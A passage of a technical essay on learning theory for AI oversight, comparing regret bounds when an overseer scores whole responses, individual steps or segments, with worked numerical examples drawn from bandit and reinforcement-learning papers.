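Normal noise can take any value, but losses must lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore cut the losses off at 0 and 1 and set σ² = 1/(192 + 96 ln T), so that the cut-off rarely applies. This adds the logarithmic factor and halves the bound. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Ito, Hatano and colleagues, 2019) removes the logarithm by using strongly correlated losses that are always 0 or 1.

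The theorem describes how regret grows, but its constants are tiny. In the ten-step example with a million responses, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a lower bound on regret of only about 450. The older bound, which has a better constant, gives about 1,800. Both are far below the simple learner's upper bound of 577,000, so theory leaves open how much regret the best learner would have in that example.

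Cohen and colleagues recreate the multitask bandit as a road network with junctions in a row, so the same lower bound applies to a driver who knows only the journey times. It also applies to rankings if the list has at most half as many places as there are items. For most particular networks, the right order of the bound is unknown, and Cohen and colleagues say this includes even a simple square grid of streets.

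### Shared and independent errors in a judge's score

In the proof the noise is part of the true losses, but a judge's errors hide the differences between options in the same way. Suppose a judge rates whole ten-step responses from 0 to 10 and is stricter on some occasions than on others. If these changes in strictness typically move the rating by one point, they have the same effect as noise of 0.1 shared by all ten steps. If the judge is instead equally strict every time but misjudges each step by about 0.1, independently, and adds up the results, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by only about 0.32.

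Suppose one option at step 6 is worse than another by 0.1, and the learner holds the other nine steps fixed. For the standard error of an option's average rating to fall to 0.1, the learner needs

- one rating if the judge scores step 6 separately, with an error of 0.1
- ten ratings if the judge gives a total with independent errors
- 100 ratings if the judge gives a total coloured by mood.

With a single score for the whole response, a reliable comparison takes several times as many ratings as with step scores, whether errors are independent or shared. Regret grows with the square root of the number of ratings needed, so scoring each of k steps reduces regret by a factor of √k when errors are independent and k when they are shared. For ten steps, the factors are about 3.2 and 10.

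Ito and colleagues show that if the losses of the parts are independent, a learner who sees only totals can achieve regret of order k√(dT), up to logarithmic factors. They conclude that correlation between the losses makes learning from totals so hard. Rejwan and Mansour reach the same order for learners who may choose any k parts. Wen points out that seeing only totals multiplies regret by k in the worst case, which matches the drop from k observations per response to one. But the learner also gets only one observation per response when the noise is independent, and regret then grows by a factor of √k, so the size of the noise in that observation matters too.

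Step scores can reduce regret by much more than a factor of k on a particular problem, because that factor compares the hardest problem for totals with the hardest problem for step scores, and these are different problems. Suppose a learner facing the adversary of Cohen and colleagues gets step scores. It uses option 1 at every step of its first response, option 2 at every step of its second, and so on through option 8. Within each response all ten scores contain the same Z, so any step with a good option has a score lower by exactly ε. Unless the good option has the same number at all ten steps, the learner has found all of them after eight responses, with a total regret of about 0.1. With totals the regret was at least 3,500. This comparison is our own, and it depends on the noise being identical at every step.

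Real judges' errors probably fall between the two cases. A judge who dislikes the tone of a response may mark down every step, and a request on a sensitive subject may make every step more harmful. Other errors, such as overlooking a wrong file name, affect only one step. A judge's mood could also shift the scores when steps are scored separately, but comparing steps within one response would remove that effect.

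An overseer who can judge only whole responses might remove much of the shared error by rating two responses to the same request in one sitting and using the difference between the scores. Bubeck and colleagues mention that two observations per round give much stronger feedback than one.

### The ten-step example with a million responses

The table gives the order of regret for k = 10, n = 8 and d = 80, with constants set to one. Each step can cause harm between 0 and 1, so a response of ten steps can cause harm between 0 and 10. The last column is regret divided by one million, the number of responses.

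| Feedback | Order of regret | Regret | Average excess harm per response, 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of all 80 parts (full information) | k√(T ln n) | 14,400 | 0.014 |
| Ten step scores | √(kdT) | 28,300 | 0.028 |
| One total, independent noise | k√(dT) | 89,400 | 0.089 |
| One total, worst case | k^(3/2)·√(dT) | 283,000 | 0.283 |

An average excess of 0.028 is equivalent to one extra maximally harmful step in every 35 responses. In the worst case for total scores, the excess is equivalent to one such step in every three or four responses.

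We calculated these figures from the published formulas, and they are useful mainly for comparison. With the constants from the proofs, the regret bounds for step scores and for totals in the worst case are both about twice as large, at 57,700 and 577,000.

Average excess harm falls in proportion to 1/√T, so a learner with worse feedback can reach the same average by using more responses. A learner who sees only totals needs ten million responses to reach an average of 0.028 if noise is independent, and 100 million in the worst case, with users bearing the extra harm in the meantime.

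All these learners use the parts that responses share. A learner could instead treat each of the 8^10 possible responses as a separate bandit arm and learn about it only by trying it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) compares the two approaches for totals of at most 1. A standard algorithm that treats N actions separately has a regret bound of order √(TN ln N), while one that uses their parts has a bound of order √(Td ln N). In the example, N is 1.07 billion and d is 80.

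Even without the logarithm, treating each response as a separate arm would give a regret bound of 10√(NT), or about 328 million over a million responses. A million responses can do at most 10 million in harm, so the bound is useless. With that many responses, the learner could try fewer than one in a thousand of the possible ones. It would need more than a trillion to get its average excess down to 0.283, the worst figure in the table.

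### When a response can do only so much harm

So far we have assumed that every step could do as much harm as any other, and that a response with ten harmful steps was ten times as bad as a response with one. Many tasks aren't like this. A coding agent may have only one chance in a session to do serious damage, such as when it gets access to the production database. Suppose instead that at most one step in each round can be harmful, and that this step may change from round to round. The total harm then lies between 0 and 1.

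This helps a learner that sees totals, because each of the ten bandit learners in the derivation above now receives a loss between 0 and 1 instead of between 0 and 10. The bound falls from 577,000 to 57,700. It is now of order √(kdT), the same order as the bound for step scores when all ten steps can be harmful.

Step scores also become more useful when at most one step per round can be harmful. The noise term V in the previous section's proof for mirror descent is the sum of the squared losses of all parts, including those the learner didn't choose. V can reach dT when every step can be harmful. If only one step per round can be harmful, only its n options have losses above zero, so V is at most nT and the bound on regret becomes √(2dT ln n), or about 18,200. With constants set to one, step scores give √(dT), or 8,900, and totals give √(kdT), or 28,300. Step scores have an advantage of √k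 because the learner can infer from a total of 1 that one of the ten steps did harm, but not which one.

This gap exists when each step has two options. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a problem in which the learner chooses +1 or −1 in each of k positions and the sizes of the losses add up to at most 1. They cite a proof that no learner that sees only totals can guarantee regret of a smaller order than k√T. A response of k steps with two options each fits this problem, with d = 2k, so k√T has the same order as √(kdT).

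A learner with step scores can do well under the weaker assumption that some action is nearly harmless, even if others are terrible. First-order regret bounds cover this case by replacing the number of rounds T with L*, the total loss of the best fixed action. *First-order regret bounds for combinatorial semi-bandits* (Neu, 2015) explains that the usual analysis does not give such a bound because its noise term includes the losses of every part, so one part that always does harm contributes as much as T. Neu's algorithm stops using parts that look clearly bad, so their estimated losses stop growing and stay close to the estimated loss of the best action. The resulting bound is of order k√(dL* ln(d/k)). The extra factor of k makes it worse than the ordinary bound if L* is close to T.

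Bubeck and Sellke (2019) remove this factor in *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* and obtain a bound of √(dL*), up to logarithmic factors. If the best fixed response causes harm of at most 1 per round, L* is at most T, and the bound is again at most √(dT). If it causes harm of 1 in 1% of rounds and none in the rest, L* is 10,000 and √(dL*) is about 890. When all ten steps can be harmful, L* can be as large as kT, and the bound can again be as large as √(kdT).

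In Bubeck and Sellke's analysis, the learner starts with a probability distribution over the loss sequences the adversary might choose. Their bound holds on average if the adversary's sequence comes from that distribution. An AI company would have to specify such a distribution for the harms of its own model before it could rely on the figure of 890.

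## When each step depends on the steps before it

In the multitask bandit, deleting a failing test at step 6 does the same expected harm whatever the coding agent did at steps 1 to 5. In real work, the harm usually depends on those earlier steps. Deleting the test is harmless if the agent has found that it covers a feature the company dropped, but it hides a fault if the agent has tried to make the test pass and given up. A score for step 6 in one situation is a poor guide to the other, so it is doubtful that the same parts recur from response to response.

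### Prefixes as states

Theorists model this dependence with a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state and picks an action, which causes a loss and leads to a next state, perhaps at random. The loss and the chances of each next state can depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The driver's road network is a simple case, with junctions as states and roads as actions, because the delay on a road doesn't depend on how the driver reached the junction. A part is now a state paired with an action, and a response of k steps uses k such pairs. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, which now assigns an action to every state.

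For text, the obvious state is the prefix, meaning the request and everything written so far. The action is the next step, and adding that step to the prefix gives the next state. The Markov property holds because the prefix contains the whole past. For an agent that uses tools, the prefix also contains what the tools return, which the agent can't fully predict.

The trouble with prefixes is that they never meet. Two routes through a city can cross at a junction, but two responses that differ at step 1 have different prefixes from then on. The states form a tree. With eight options per step and a single request, there are 8 parts at step 1, 64 at step 2, and so on up to step 10:

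8 + 8^2 + … + 8^10 = 1,227,133,512.

So d is about 1.2 billion instead of 80. If a million responses are spread evenly over the tree, each possible sequence of the first six steps appears about four times, so the learner can learn something about the early steps but almost nothing about the late ones.

With this d, √(kdT) is about 111 million for a million responses, which is as vacuous as the 328 million from treating every response as a separate arm. Even with step scores, the learner would need about 150 billion responses to bring its average excess harm down to 0.283. When parts recurred, a learner that saw only total scores reached that figure after a million responses.

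On a tree, step scores can reduce the minimax regret by at most a factor of about k. If only the last step can incur a loss, its score equals the total, so step scores add nothing, and the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with one arm for each of the 8^10 responses. A learner who sees only totals can treat any problem on the tree as this bandit problem, with losses up to k instead of 1, so its regret is at most k times as large, ignoring constants. Dividing the bound of 328 million by ten still leaves it useless. Step scores can make a real difference only if states recur or the learner has a model that applies what it learns in one state to others.

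### When states recur

Suppose at each step the coding agent is in one of S = 20 states, which record things like whether the tests pass and whether the agent has made a backup. The states have to record everything that affects later harm, or the Markov property fails. There are now d = kSn = 1,600 parts.

*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) proves a regret bound of order √(k⁴SnT), up to logarithms, for a learner who sees only totals but knows where each action leads. No learner can achieve a better order when Sn is at least k². The best possible order with step losses was already known to be √(k²SnT). Since d = kSn, these are k^(3/2)·√(dT) and √(kdT), the same orders as for fixed parts, and step scores again reduce the order of regret by a factor of k. In the example, after a million responses, these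 expressions come to about 1.26 million for totals and 126,000 for step scores, or 1.26 and 0.126 per response on the 0-to-10 scale. The bound for totals also has a k³√T term, which adds another million here.

The algorithm applies importance weighting to totals, as in the multitask bandit, but divides by the probability of visiting each state–action pair plus a small constant that limits the noise. The estimates include harm done before the learner reached the state. Given the state, that harm doesn't depend on which action the learner takes next, so it cancels when the learner compares actions.

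The estimates are noisiest in states that the learner rarely visits, and the best policy may visit those states often. The algorithm therefore lowers the estimated loss of actions that lead towards those states, so that the learner visits them more often.

Lancewicki and Mansour show that the bound can't be improved, using an example in which the learner goes to one of the S states at random and stays there for the whole response. Each state contains a copy of Cohen and colleagues' hard multitask bandit. A state gets about T/S responses and contributes regret of order k²√(nT/S), so the total over the S states is of order k²√(SnT).

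If the learner must also find out where its actions lead, the best known bounds are of order k³S√(nT) for totals and k²S√(nT) for step losses. They again differ by a factor of k, but the best possible order is unknown in both cases. In the example, the bound for totals is about 57 million, which is vacuous, and the bound for step losses is about 5.7 million. The bound for totals is still much smaller than the one from Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor, who began the study of totals in Markov decision processes in 2021, with losses from a fixed distribution. In the form that Lancewicki and Mansour give for losses that vary by step, that earlier bound is about 29 billion in the example.

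The advantage of step scores also depends on the algorithm. Lancewicki and Mansour use policy optimisation, which is closely related to PPO, a common algorithm for training language models. The best bounds they know of for policy optimisation with step losses are no better than their own bounds with total losses. Theorists have proved the factor-k saving only for a less efficient family of methods, which work with the frequencies of all state–action pairs at once. A company that trains with something like PPO therefore has no proven guarantee of that saving yet.

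### Features that carry over between states

A learner doesn't need states to recur if it knows which features of a situation matter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe each state–action pair by p known features and assume that its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with the same unknown weights for every pair. A score for one prefix then gives information about the weights, and so about every other prefix.

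If the learner knows where actions lead and sees only the total score, regret is of order p√(kT), and Liu and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. This order doesn't depend on the number of states. With p = 100 features, k = 10 steps and T = 1,000,000 responses, p√(kT) is about 316,000, whether there are 20 states or 153 million, the number of prefixes in the tree. The order also stays the same when the overseer scores shorter segments, as the next section explains.

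The bound applies only if someone supplies features of which harm is a weighted sum. An AI company might try its model's internal representation of the prefix, but harm may not be linear in that representation.

### Fitting step losses to a log of totals

AI companies often want to train a new policy on a log of old responses that have one score each. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a simple way to turn such a log into one with step scores.

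1. Split the log into two halves.
2. On the first half, consider a class of candidate functions that assign a loss to each state–action pair. Pick the one whose step losses add up most nearly to the recorded totals, by least squares.
3. In the second half, fill in the step losses that this function assigns.
4. Run any training algorithm that expects step losses.

Let N be the number of logged responses, M the number of candidate functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. Jia and colleagues work with rewards, and they scale the total to lie between 0 and 1. If the true function is among the candidates, the fitted one misjudges the average total of any policy by at most order

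k^(3/2) × √(C ln(M/δ) / N).

C measures how well the log covers the policy. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy reaches a state–action pair to how often the logging policy did, over all steps and pairs. If the logging policy chose among eight options at random and a new policy always takes the same one, then C is 8 in the multitask bandit. The corresponding ratio for whole ten-step responses is 8^10, or about a billion. Earlier analyses of learning from totals mostly depended on the whole-response ratio, which made learning from totals look hopeless.

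It's surprising that the smaller ratio is enough, because the fit only makes the totals correct. A function could assign 0.4 too much at one step and 0.4 too little at another, and a new policy that changed one of these steps might expose the error.

Errors in the fitted delays for individual roads usually don't make the total for a route wrong. Suppose roads A and B lead into a junction and roads C and D lead out. The logged drivers chose their road out without regard to their road in, so the log contains all four combinations, and the fitted total is right for each. The errors on A and B must then each cancel the error on C, so A and B have the same error. By the same reasoning, C and D share the opposite error. The fitted delays may be 0.4 too high on both roads in and 0.4 too low on both roads out, but the total is right for every route, even for a driver who favours a combination that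 was rare in the log.

Jia and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for any Markov decision process. At a state that the logging policy visits often, the errors made so far must add up to nearly the same number however the response got there, and the errors still to come must nearly cancel it. If these sums varied, many logged totals would be wrong, because the Markov property lets any path into the state be followed by any path out of it. Each common state therefore has its own number, and a common step changes the running error by roughly the difference between the numbers at its two ends. Along a response made of common steps, these differences nearly cancel. The total for a new policy's response can be far off only if the response includes a step that is rare in the log, and at any one step this happens at most C times as often as under the logging policy. Over the whole response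 this adds up to a factor of kC, whereas comparing whole responses would have multiplied the ratios of the ten steps.

The theorem shows how the log must grow with k but does not estimate its size well. In the multitask example with a million logged responses, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an error of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the constants in the proof multiply this by about 345.

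On the hardest problems, even a learner with step scores needs on the order of C/ε² logged responses to come within ε of the best policy. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that step scores have no significant statistical advantage on logged data, meaning that the advantage is at most a power of k. They leave removing such powers to further research. A power of k may matter a great deal to an overseer deciding whether to score ten steps or one response.

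The argument about roads also assumes that different responses can reach the same state. If the state is the whole prefix, the junction reached by road A and the same junction reached by road B are two different states, and their errors can differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that append one token at a time, where C becomes essentially the ratio for whole responses. C can still be small if the new policy stays close to the old one. If no step becomes more than 1.1 times as likely, C is at most 1.1^10, or about 2.6, for ten steps. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this limit is more than 10^41.

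Overseers often compare two responses instead of scoring each. The same method works if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a response rises smoothly with the difference between the two totals. The error has an extra factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and about 4.9 billion for V = 10. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model and not to their proof, because when one response is far better than the other, the overseer's choice is nearly certain and reveals little about the size of the difference.

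### Step scores from reruns

A learner that can restart from the middle of a response can also get step scores from totals. It reruns the rest of the response many times from just before step 6 and many times from just after it, then compares the average totals. The difference is called the step's advantage. It resembles Christiano's definition of the loss of a decision, except that Christiano's definition assumes aligned behavior after the decision, while here the system continues with its current policy.

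Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages under any policy can serve as step scores, because a policy that is best by these scores is also best by the true totals. Some training methods instead score each step by the expected total from that step onwards, which can rank options wrongly. For example, option X might do 0.5 harm at step 1 and none afterwards, while option Y does no harm at step 1 but leads to 0.3 harm at step 2. Y is better, but this method counts its harm at both steps, so Y scores 0.6 and X looks better at 0.5. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which using this kind of score loses at least a third of the largest possible total.

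### Choosing what to try

A learner may not start with a log that has good coverage. It must then choose which responses to try, and it learns only about those.

In this case, the method of fitting step scores first can fail forever. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-step example that uses rewards, so higher is better. Step 1 earns 0.20 whatever the learner does. At step 2, option 1 earns 0.20 and option 2 earns 0.19. The learner also considers a false hypothesis, in which step 1 earns nothing and the two options at step 2 earn 0.38 and 0.39. Under both hypotheses, a response with option 2 earns 0.39 in total. A learner that settles on the false hypothesis therefore keeps choosing option 2 and never sees a total that contradicts its belief that option 2 is better. It loses 0.01 per response, or 10,000 over a million responses.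 A single score for step 1 would rule out the false hypothesis, because the score would be 0.20 instead of 0.

Chen and colleagues avoid the trap by choosing the reward hypothesis together with a prediction of the total. In each round, their algorithm prefers the combination with the highest predicted total among those that agree well with the evidence. In the example, the true hypothesis predicts 0.40 for option 1, and the false one predicts at most 0.39 for any option. The algorithm therefore tries option 1, gets 0.40 where the false hypothesis predicts 0.38, and drops the false hypothesis.

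In each round, the learner generates k responses, one for each h from 1 to k, following its current policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. Responses that switch after step 5 and those that switch after step 6 differ only in which policy chose step 6, so comparing their averages helps isolate that step's contribution.

The algorithm needs on the order of C_cov·p·k³/ε² responses, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best policy. Here p is roughly the number of parameters in the learner's model, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The coverability C_cov is the value of C for the best possible log, measured against every policy the learner considers. We calculate that it is 8 in the multitask bandit and 8^10 in the tree of prefixes. Chen and colleagues report that a standard algorithm with step rewards needs fewer responses by a factor of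 about k.

When the current state and action determine the next state, as in plain text generation, a simpler algorithm works. The reward for a step is then the value of taking it minus the value of the next state, so the learner only needs to model values. The algorithm's bound grows as k⁴ instead of k³.

### A problem that only step scores make easy

Chen and colleagues also construct a problem where totals are exponentially worse than step rewards. It has two steps.

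1. Take a large set of directions in a space of p dimensions, with no two of them close together. One of them, v, is secretly the right one.
2. At step 1 the learner picks a direction a, which takes it to a state of its own. Its choice at step 2 makes no difference.
3. Let x measure how close a is to v. It is 1 if a is the right direction, and at most 2/3 if it isn't.
4. Step 1 earns (1 + x + max(0, x − 2/3))/3 on average, and step 2 earns (1 − x)/3.

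The reward for step 2 depends directly on x, so a learner who sees it knows, apart from noise, how close each guess was. The learner can then locate v from guesses in different directions, much as one can locate a place on a map from its distances to several landmarks. Existing algorithms need on the order of p²/ε² responses to do this.

The x terms cancel when the step rewards are added, so every wrong guess earns a total of 2/3, no matter how close it is, and the right one earns 7/9. A learner who sees only totals has to try the directions one after another. The number of directions can grow exponentially with p, and the construction allows about 640 million for p = 100. With step rewards, the corresponding figure, p²/ε², is one million for the same p and ε = 0.1.

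This doesn't contradict the results on coverage. Every first choice leads to its own state, so no log can cover all policies unless C is at least the number of directions. The bound of Jia and colleagues and the bound for Chen and colleagues' own algorithm both grow with coverage, so for this problem they also require hundreds of millions of responses. A learner with step rewards avoids this requirement because it uses the fact that the rewards in all states depend on x in the same simple way, so it can generalise from a few states without visiting every one.

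The total loses this structure because the reward for step 1 is slightly nonlinear. That reward rises with x at one rate up to 2/3 and at twice that rate afterwards. Without this bend, both rewards and their sum would be linear, and the learner could use the total as in the model of Liu and colleagues. In the actual total, the linear parts cancel, leaving only the bend, which affects a single direction.

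Language-model responses resemble this problem in that prefixes hardly ever recur, so the learner has to rely on a model that generalises. But the construction also needs one step to gain exactly what the other loses for every choice but one, and we know of no evidence that responses behave this way. Partial cancellation is more plausible, as when an agent saves time by skipping an investigation at step 2 but then spends time on repairs at step 7. If step 2 in the construction cancelled only 90% of the effect of x, the total would rise as guesses got closer, at about a tenth of the rate of the step scores. With equal noise, learning from the total would then take roughly a hundred times as many responses as learning from the step scores, but the number needed wouldn't grow exponentially with p.

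### When people can judge only short pieces

The comparison so far assumes that an overseer can score a whole response, which may be false for a book or a large program. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yan and Lipton studied an overseer who can reliably judge outputs only up to a certain length.

Yan and Lipton split the writer into two policies. A high-level policy chooses the next goal, such as an argument to add, and a low-level policy writes the passage that achieves it. If an essay has 100 steps, in ten passages of ten steps each, an overseer who can judge ten steps at a time can review either one passage or the whole outline at once.

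A passage can be good in itself and still leave the essay with no good way to continue. Yan and Lipton therefore add a large bonus for ending exactly at the goal. In this example the bonus is at least 200, while the rewards for a passage's ten steps total at most 10. The high-level policy can then plan as if every passage will end at its goal, without accounting for the other ways it might end.

If the overseer gives numerical scores, scoring passages is enough. Yan and Lipton prove that the regret of the whole essay is at most on the order of the sum of the regrets from learning each kind of passage, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of attempts, T. Errors in the passages therefore add up rather than multiply. With a standard learning algorithm for each passage, total regret grows as √T.

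The sum runs over every combination of a starting state and a goal, counting equivalent combinations once. For example, two identical rooms in a maze are equivalent, so what the learner finds out in one applies in the other. If the starting state is the entire essay so far and no two essays are equivalent, the sum becomes enormous for the same reason as in the tree of prefixes.

Short judgments may not be enough if the overseer only compares passages. These comparisons can show the best way to write argument A and the best way to write argument B, but not whether the essay should contain A or B. Yan and Lipton prove that a learner's regret may stay constant however many such comparisons it gets. The learner also needs comparisons of outlines, which the overseer can make in two ways.

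- The overseer can judge each outline by how well the current model would write its passages. With N passage comparisons and N′ outline comparisons, the error is then of order 1/√N + 1/√N′. However, the overseer has to keep track of what the model can currently do.
- The overseer can instead imagine that the model writes every passage perfectly. This is easier, but the judgments are biased, and the error is of order 1/N^(1/4) + 1/√N′. Halving the part of the error that comes from passages then takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four.

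Yan and Lipton assume that people already know a good way of setting goals and that the model can always reach them. Their definition of regret compares the learner with the best policy that follows those goals, so it doesn't count harm that the goals cause. They suggest using a bandit algorithm to choose among several ways of setting goals, which relaxes the first assumption as long as one of the candidates is good.

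## Judging segments, and spending a fixed number of labels

An overseer who can't score every step can still give more than one score per response. Someone reviewing a coding agent's ten-step session could score steps 1 to 5 together and then steps 6 to 10, and the learner would see two totals. Each group of consecutive steps scored together is a segment. If a response's k steps are divided into G equal segments, each segment has k/G steps.

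### How regret depends on segment length

In the multitask bandit, every segment is a smaller multitask bandit with k/G steps and d/G parts, and the learner sees only its total. Suppose all steps of a segment share the same noise, the worst case for a learner who sees totals. We can then put k/G and d/G into the formula for whole responses, k^(3/2)·√(dT), to get the regret from one segment:

(k/G)^(3/2) × √(dT/G) = k^(3/2)·√(dT)/G².

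Multiplying by the G segments gives k^(3/2)·√(dT)/G, which is the same as

(k/G) × √(kdT).

Regret with step scores is of order √(kdT), so regret grows in proportion to segment length. If the noise is independent from step to step, the same substitution in k√(dT) gives √(k/G) × √(kdT), and regret grows with the square root of segment length.

We derived this ourselves. The upper bound holds because the learner can run a separate algorithm for each segment. For the lower bound, an adversary can give each segment its own copy of the hard problem that Cohen and colleagues constructed, with a new random number Z for each. If all the segments shared one Z, the learner could remove the noise by subtracting one segment's score from another's.

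The table shows the order of regret for a million responses of ten steps with eight options each, with constants set to one.

| Segments per response (G) | Steps per segment | Regret, shared noise | Regret, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 283,000 | 89,400 |
| 2 | 5 | 141,000 | 63,200 |
| 5 | 2 | 56,600 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 28,300 | 28,300 |

If noise is shared, the first extra score per response reduces regret the most. Going from one score to two reduces it by 141,000, while going from five to ten reduces it by only 28,300.

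### Thumbs up or thumbs down

Many overseers only approve or reject. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a learner can do with one such verdict per segment. In one of its examples, an annotator gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to each part of a recorded car journey, such as crossing an intersection or parking.

Their model is a Markov decision process with k steps, cut into G segments of equal length. Each state–action pair has a fixed reward between −r and r. If the rewards in a segment add up to x, the overseer gives a thumbs-up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a segment with a total of 0 gets a thumbs-up half the time. This function, the sigmoid, is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

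The learner tries to maximise total reward rather than the number of thumbs-up. Niladri Chatterji and colleagues earlier studied a learner that maximises the chance of a thumbs-up for the whole response. Because the sigmoid is curved, the best policy for that goal may have to remember what happened earlier in the response, which makes it hard to compute. A learner that tries to infer the underlying rewards can use an ordinary planning algorithm.

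Du and colleagues propose a form of Thompson sampling for a learner that knows where its actions lead. The algorithm does the following for each response.

1. It finds the rewards that best explain all past verdicts, using logistic regression with a penalty on large values.
2. It adds random noise to these rewards, with more noise where past segments provide little evidence.
3. It computes the best policy for the noisy rewards and follows it for one response.
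4. It records the G new verdicts.

If the learner doesn't know where its actions lead, it estimates this from experience and adds a bonus to the rewards of state-action pairs it has rarely tried.

The regret of this algorithm grows as √T, with a factor of exp(kr/2G). The rest of the bound grows with k² and with the cubes of the numbers of states and actions. Du and colleagues did not try to make that part tight, because they wanted to find out whether the exponential factor is necessary. They prove that it nearly is. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, some problems force every learner to have regret of order at least

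exp((1/2 − c)·kr/G) × √(SnGT)

once T is large enough, where S is the number of states and n the number of actions.

For responses of 100 steps with r = 0.5, the exponential factor is 72 billion with one verdict per response, 12.2 with ten verdicts and 1.3 with 100.

The reason is that the sigmoid is flat at its ends. Suppose every step of a response earns the maximum of 0.5, and the learner is estimating what would happen if one step earned nothing instead.

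- With one verdict for the whole response, x falls from 50 to 49.5. The chance of a thumbs-down rises from about 1 in 5 × 10^21 to 1 in 3 × 10^21, so the overseer approves every response either way.
- With ten verdicts, x falls from 5 to 4.5 in the affected segment, and the chance of a thumbs-down there rises from 0.67% to 1.1%. The learner needs a few thousand verdicts to notice.
- With 100 verdicts, x falls from 0.5 to 0 at the affected step, and the chance of a thumbs-up falls from 62% to 50%. About a hundred verdicts are enough.

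The slope of the sigmoid at x is 1/(e^x + e^(−x) + 2), or roughly e^(−x) when x is large. The number of verdicts needed to detect a small change is inversely proportional to the slope, so it grows like e^x. Regret grows with the square root of that number, so it grows like e^(x/2), and x can be as large as kr/G.

The hard problem in the proof puts every segment on the flat part. The learner starts in a random state, where one action leads to a state that earns r at every later step and all other actions lead to a state that earns slightly less. Each segment's total is close to kr/G whatever the learner does.

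Regret can never exceed 2krT, or 100 per response in this example, so the figure of 72 billion is not a forecast of regret. With one verdict per response, the lower bound applies only after more than 10^20 responses. Over any realistic period, a learner would see almost only thumbs-up and learn nothing.

The lower bound also contains √G, so shortening the segments eventually stops helping. The table uses exp(kr/2G) × √G with k = 100 and r = 0.5, leaving out everything that doesn't depend on G.

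| Verdicts per response (G) | Largest segment total (kr/G) | exp(kr/2G) | exp(kr/2G) × √G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| 10 | 5 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| 25 | 2 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

In the hard problem, one choice affects all 100 steps. Cutting the response into more segments divides this effect among more verdicts, but each verdict near the middle of the sigmoid is about as random as a coin flip, however short the segment. Past 50 verdicts, the extra randomness outweighs the benefit of the steeper slope.

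Du and colleagues ran their algorithms on a small simulated problem with nine states and five actions, for 30,000 responses of 100 steps with r = 0.5. At each step, the best action led to a good state worth 0.5 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to a bad state worth −0.5. The other four actions reversed these probabilities. Averaged over 20 runs, regret fell rapidly as the number of verdicts per response rose from 1 to 100, and the decrease was greatest below 20.

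We calculate that a learner choosing at random earns about −24 per response. With one verdict per response, it would almost certainly see only thumbs-down for all 30,000 responses, so we would expect the steep rise in regret at G = 1.

How much this matters for a real overseer depends on where typical responses fall on the curve. An overseer who approves half of all responses is at the steepest point, where the slope is 0.25. One who approves 99% of them is at x = 4.6, where the slope is 0.0099. The learner then needs about 25 times as many verdicts to detect the same small improvement, and its regret is about five times as high. We infer from the formula that an AI company could avoid some of this by asking for a thumbs-up only when a segment is better than the model's current average. Du and colleagues assume that the overseer approves half of the segments with a total reward of zero, and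 don't consider moving that point.

### Summed scores for each segment

Du and colleagues also consider an overseer who reports the sum of the rewards in each segment. Each step has independent noise, and a segment's score includes the summed noise of its steps.

Their algorithm first looks for the mix of policies that gives the most information about whichever combination of rewards is hardest to measure, and explores by following that mix for a fixed number of responses. It then estimates the rewards by least squares and, for each new response, follows the policy with the highest optimistic estimate.

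Its regret is of order Sn√(kT), up to logarithms and terms that don't grow with √T. No learner can do better than order √(SnkT). Neither expression contains G, and the number of segments affects the upper bound only through a logarithm. Du and colleagues conclude that judging more segments hardly helps if the overseer reports sums. More segments give the learner more observations, but each covers fewer steps. They argue that these two effects cancel out when the learner estimates the total reward of a whole response.

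In simulations with three states, five actions and 1,000 responses of 100 steps, regret was almost constant when there were few segments and fell slightly when there were many. The algorithm is mainly a theoretical tool because it is slow to compute and can need a very long exploration phase. In our ten-step example with a score for every step, the formula gives about 185 million exploratory responses.

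The conclusion seems to contradict the first table in this section, where ten scores per response reduce regret by a factor of √10 even if the noise is independent. The gap between the upper and lower bounds, a factor of √(Sn), can reconcile the two. Du and colleagues describe their bounds as optimal in k and G, which treats the number of states, S, as fixed. But the multitask bandit needs a separate state for each step, because the third option at step 4 and the third option at step 5 are different parts with different losses. S therefore equals k, and Sn equals d.

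The bounds become d√(kT) and √(kdT), which are 253,000 and 28,300 in the ten-step example. The 89,400 for one total and the 28,300 for ten step scores both fall within this range. The bounds differ by a factor of √d = √(kn), so they are too far apart to reveal an advantage of √k.

Step scores do give an advantage in this case. If we repeat Cohen and colleagues' argument with independent noise of standard deviation 1, a learner who sees only totals has regret of at least k√(dT)/8. This is √k times the order of the lower bound, which a learner with step scores can match up to logarithmic factors. This is our reading, and Du and colleagues do not discuss the case.

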